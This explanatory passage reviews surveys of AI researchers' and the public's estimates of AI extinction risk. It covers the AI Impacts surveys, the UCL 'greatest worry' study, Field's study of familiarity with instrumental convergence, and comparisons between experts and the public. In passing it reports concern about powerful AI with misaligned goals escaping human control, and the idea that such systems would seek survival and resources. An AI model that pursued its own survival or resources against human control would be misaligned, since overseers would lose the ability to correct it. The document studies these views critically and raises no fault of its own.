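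Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went to participants in order to reduce bias, which would make little sense if she wanted a biased result. These are good reasons to doubt that the funders influenced the numbers, but a funder can still affect the debate by choosing to pay for a survey about extinction rather than one about, say, surveillance.

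O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risk. The first point is fair, because the 2023 participants expected an even chance of machines outdoing people at all tasks by 2047 but at all occupations only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. AI Impacts accepts that such forecasts are unreliable, but replies that every policy on AI depends on somebody's guess about the future.

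The second point is weaker. The same survey asked 1,345 people about 11 dangers. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when the dangers were ranked by "extreme" concern.

People who write "5%" may also mean something far smaller. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, but giving AI researchers the lightning example would test it directly.

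Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The questions also cover permanent disempowerment, and she thinks extinction may be a small part of what researchers had in mind. "Existential risk" therefore describes what the surveys measured more accurately than "extinction" does.

### Asking for the greatest worry

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and his colleagues at University College London asked researchers to write down the "one thing" that most worried them about AI. They published the results in March 2026. They had invited 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI to an online archive, including scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the final analysis includes only 4,260 people, about 4.3% of those invited. Of these, 3,718 answered the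 question about their greatest worry.

No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%.

That figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put "alignment and control" in a separate category, with 4.0%, although most accounts of how AI could cause extinction centre on losing control of it. Together the two categories would have up to 7.4%, more than jobs, but the combined share may be lower because the team could count one answer in as many as three categories. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Even so, the article's full title includes the answer "Our survey suggests not".

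The low figure is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because naming your greatest worry is a different task from estimating a probability. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% but worry more about fake videos, which are already a problem. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern among the American public when it asked about extinction in both ways.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar mismatch. It asked them to pick from 24 areas of AI risk the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only in the areas they knew well but chose their top concerns from the full list.

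In 2023, roughly two in five of the researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. "Experts fear extinction" is a fair summary only in that sense, because the surveys don't show that most researchers expect extinction or that it is their main worry. The opposite claim, that experts don't fear extinction, is true only in the sense that few of them put it first, since someone who wrote "misinformation" in the London survey had not said that extinction was unlikely.

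Experts also disagree widely about the size of the risk. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a forecasting study the same year, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 0.38%.

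### Do sceptics know less about the argument?

One possible reason experts disagree is that sceptics have not studied the case for worrying. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Participants rated how well they knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence, which is Bostrom's claim that machines with very different goals would all find survival and resources useful.

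Only 21% knew that idea well or fairly well. Field mistakenly writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it. In his results, 63% had either never heard of it or had *only* heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers, although Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong.

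The correlation also doesn't show that learning the idea makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About one participant in eleven was a safety researcher, and most of these came from a fellowship programme that Field himself attended. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the rest, so they may explain much of the correlation. A sceptic could also argue that people worry because they know less about machine learning, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

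Field's experiment gives some evidence against his explanation. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings by Russell, Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. The test was weak, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people got past this stage, but a simple lack of information should have been easier to correct. In any case, most participants didn't dismiss the danger. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

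### Putting the same questions to both groups

When researchers and the public answer similar questions, researchers are more hopeful. In 2019 Zhang, Dafoe and others asked machine-learning researchers about the same range of outcomes they had put to the American public a year earlier. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part. The participants' median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 27% for one good on balance, 10% for one bad on balance and 2% for an extremely bad one. In the survey of the public, more people expected a bad outcome than a good one.

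These results can be compared only in direction, because the researchers gave a probability for every outcome, while members of the public had to choose one. The 12% figure is the share of Americans who chose "extremely bad", and the 2% figure is the chance researchers gave that outcome, so the two figures don't show that the public was six times as worried.

O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions directly from British polls, which allows a closer comparison. Nine percent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in 2023. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those based in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

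The two groups' views on harms were much closer, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the American public similarly found that the experts were more optimistic but that both groups wanted more regulation.

Researchers are more optimistic than the public, but many still see danger. In another survey, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

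None of these comparisons measures fear of extinction alone. The closest match in wording comes from the Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the AI Impacts survey. Before the talk, the audience's average estimate was about three times the researchers' 16.2%, but the audience was not typical of the public and the wording differed slightly. To compare researchers with the public properly, a pollster would have to ask a representative sample of adults the exact AI Impacts question.
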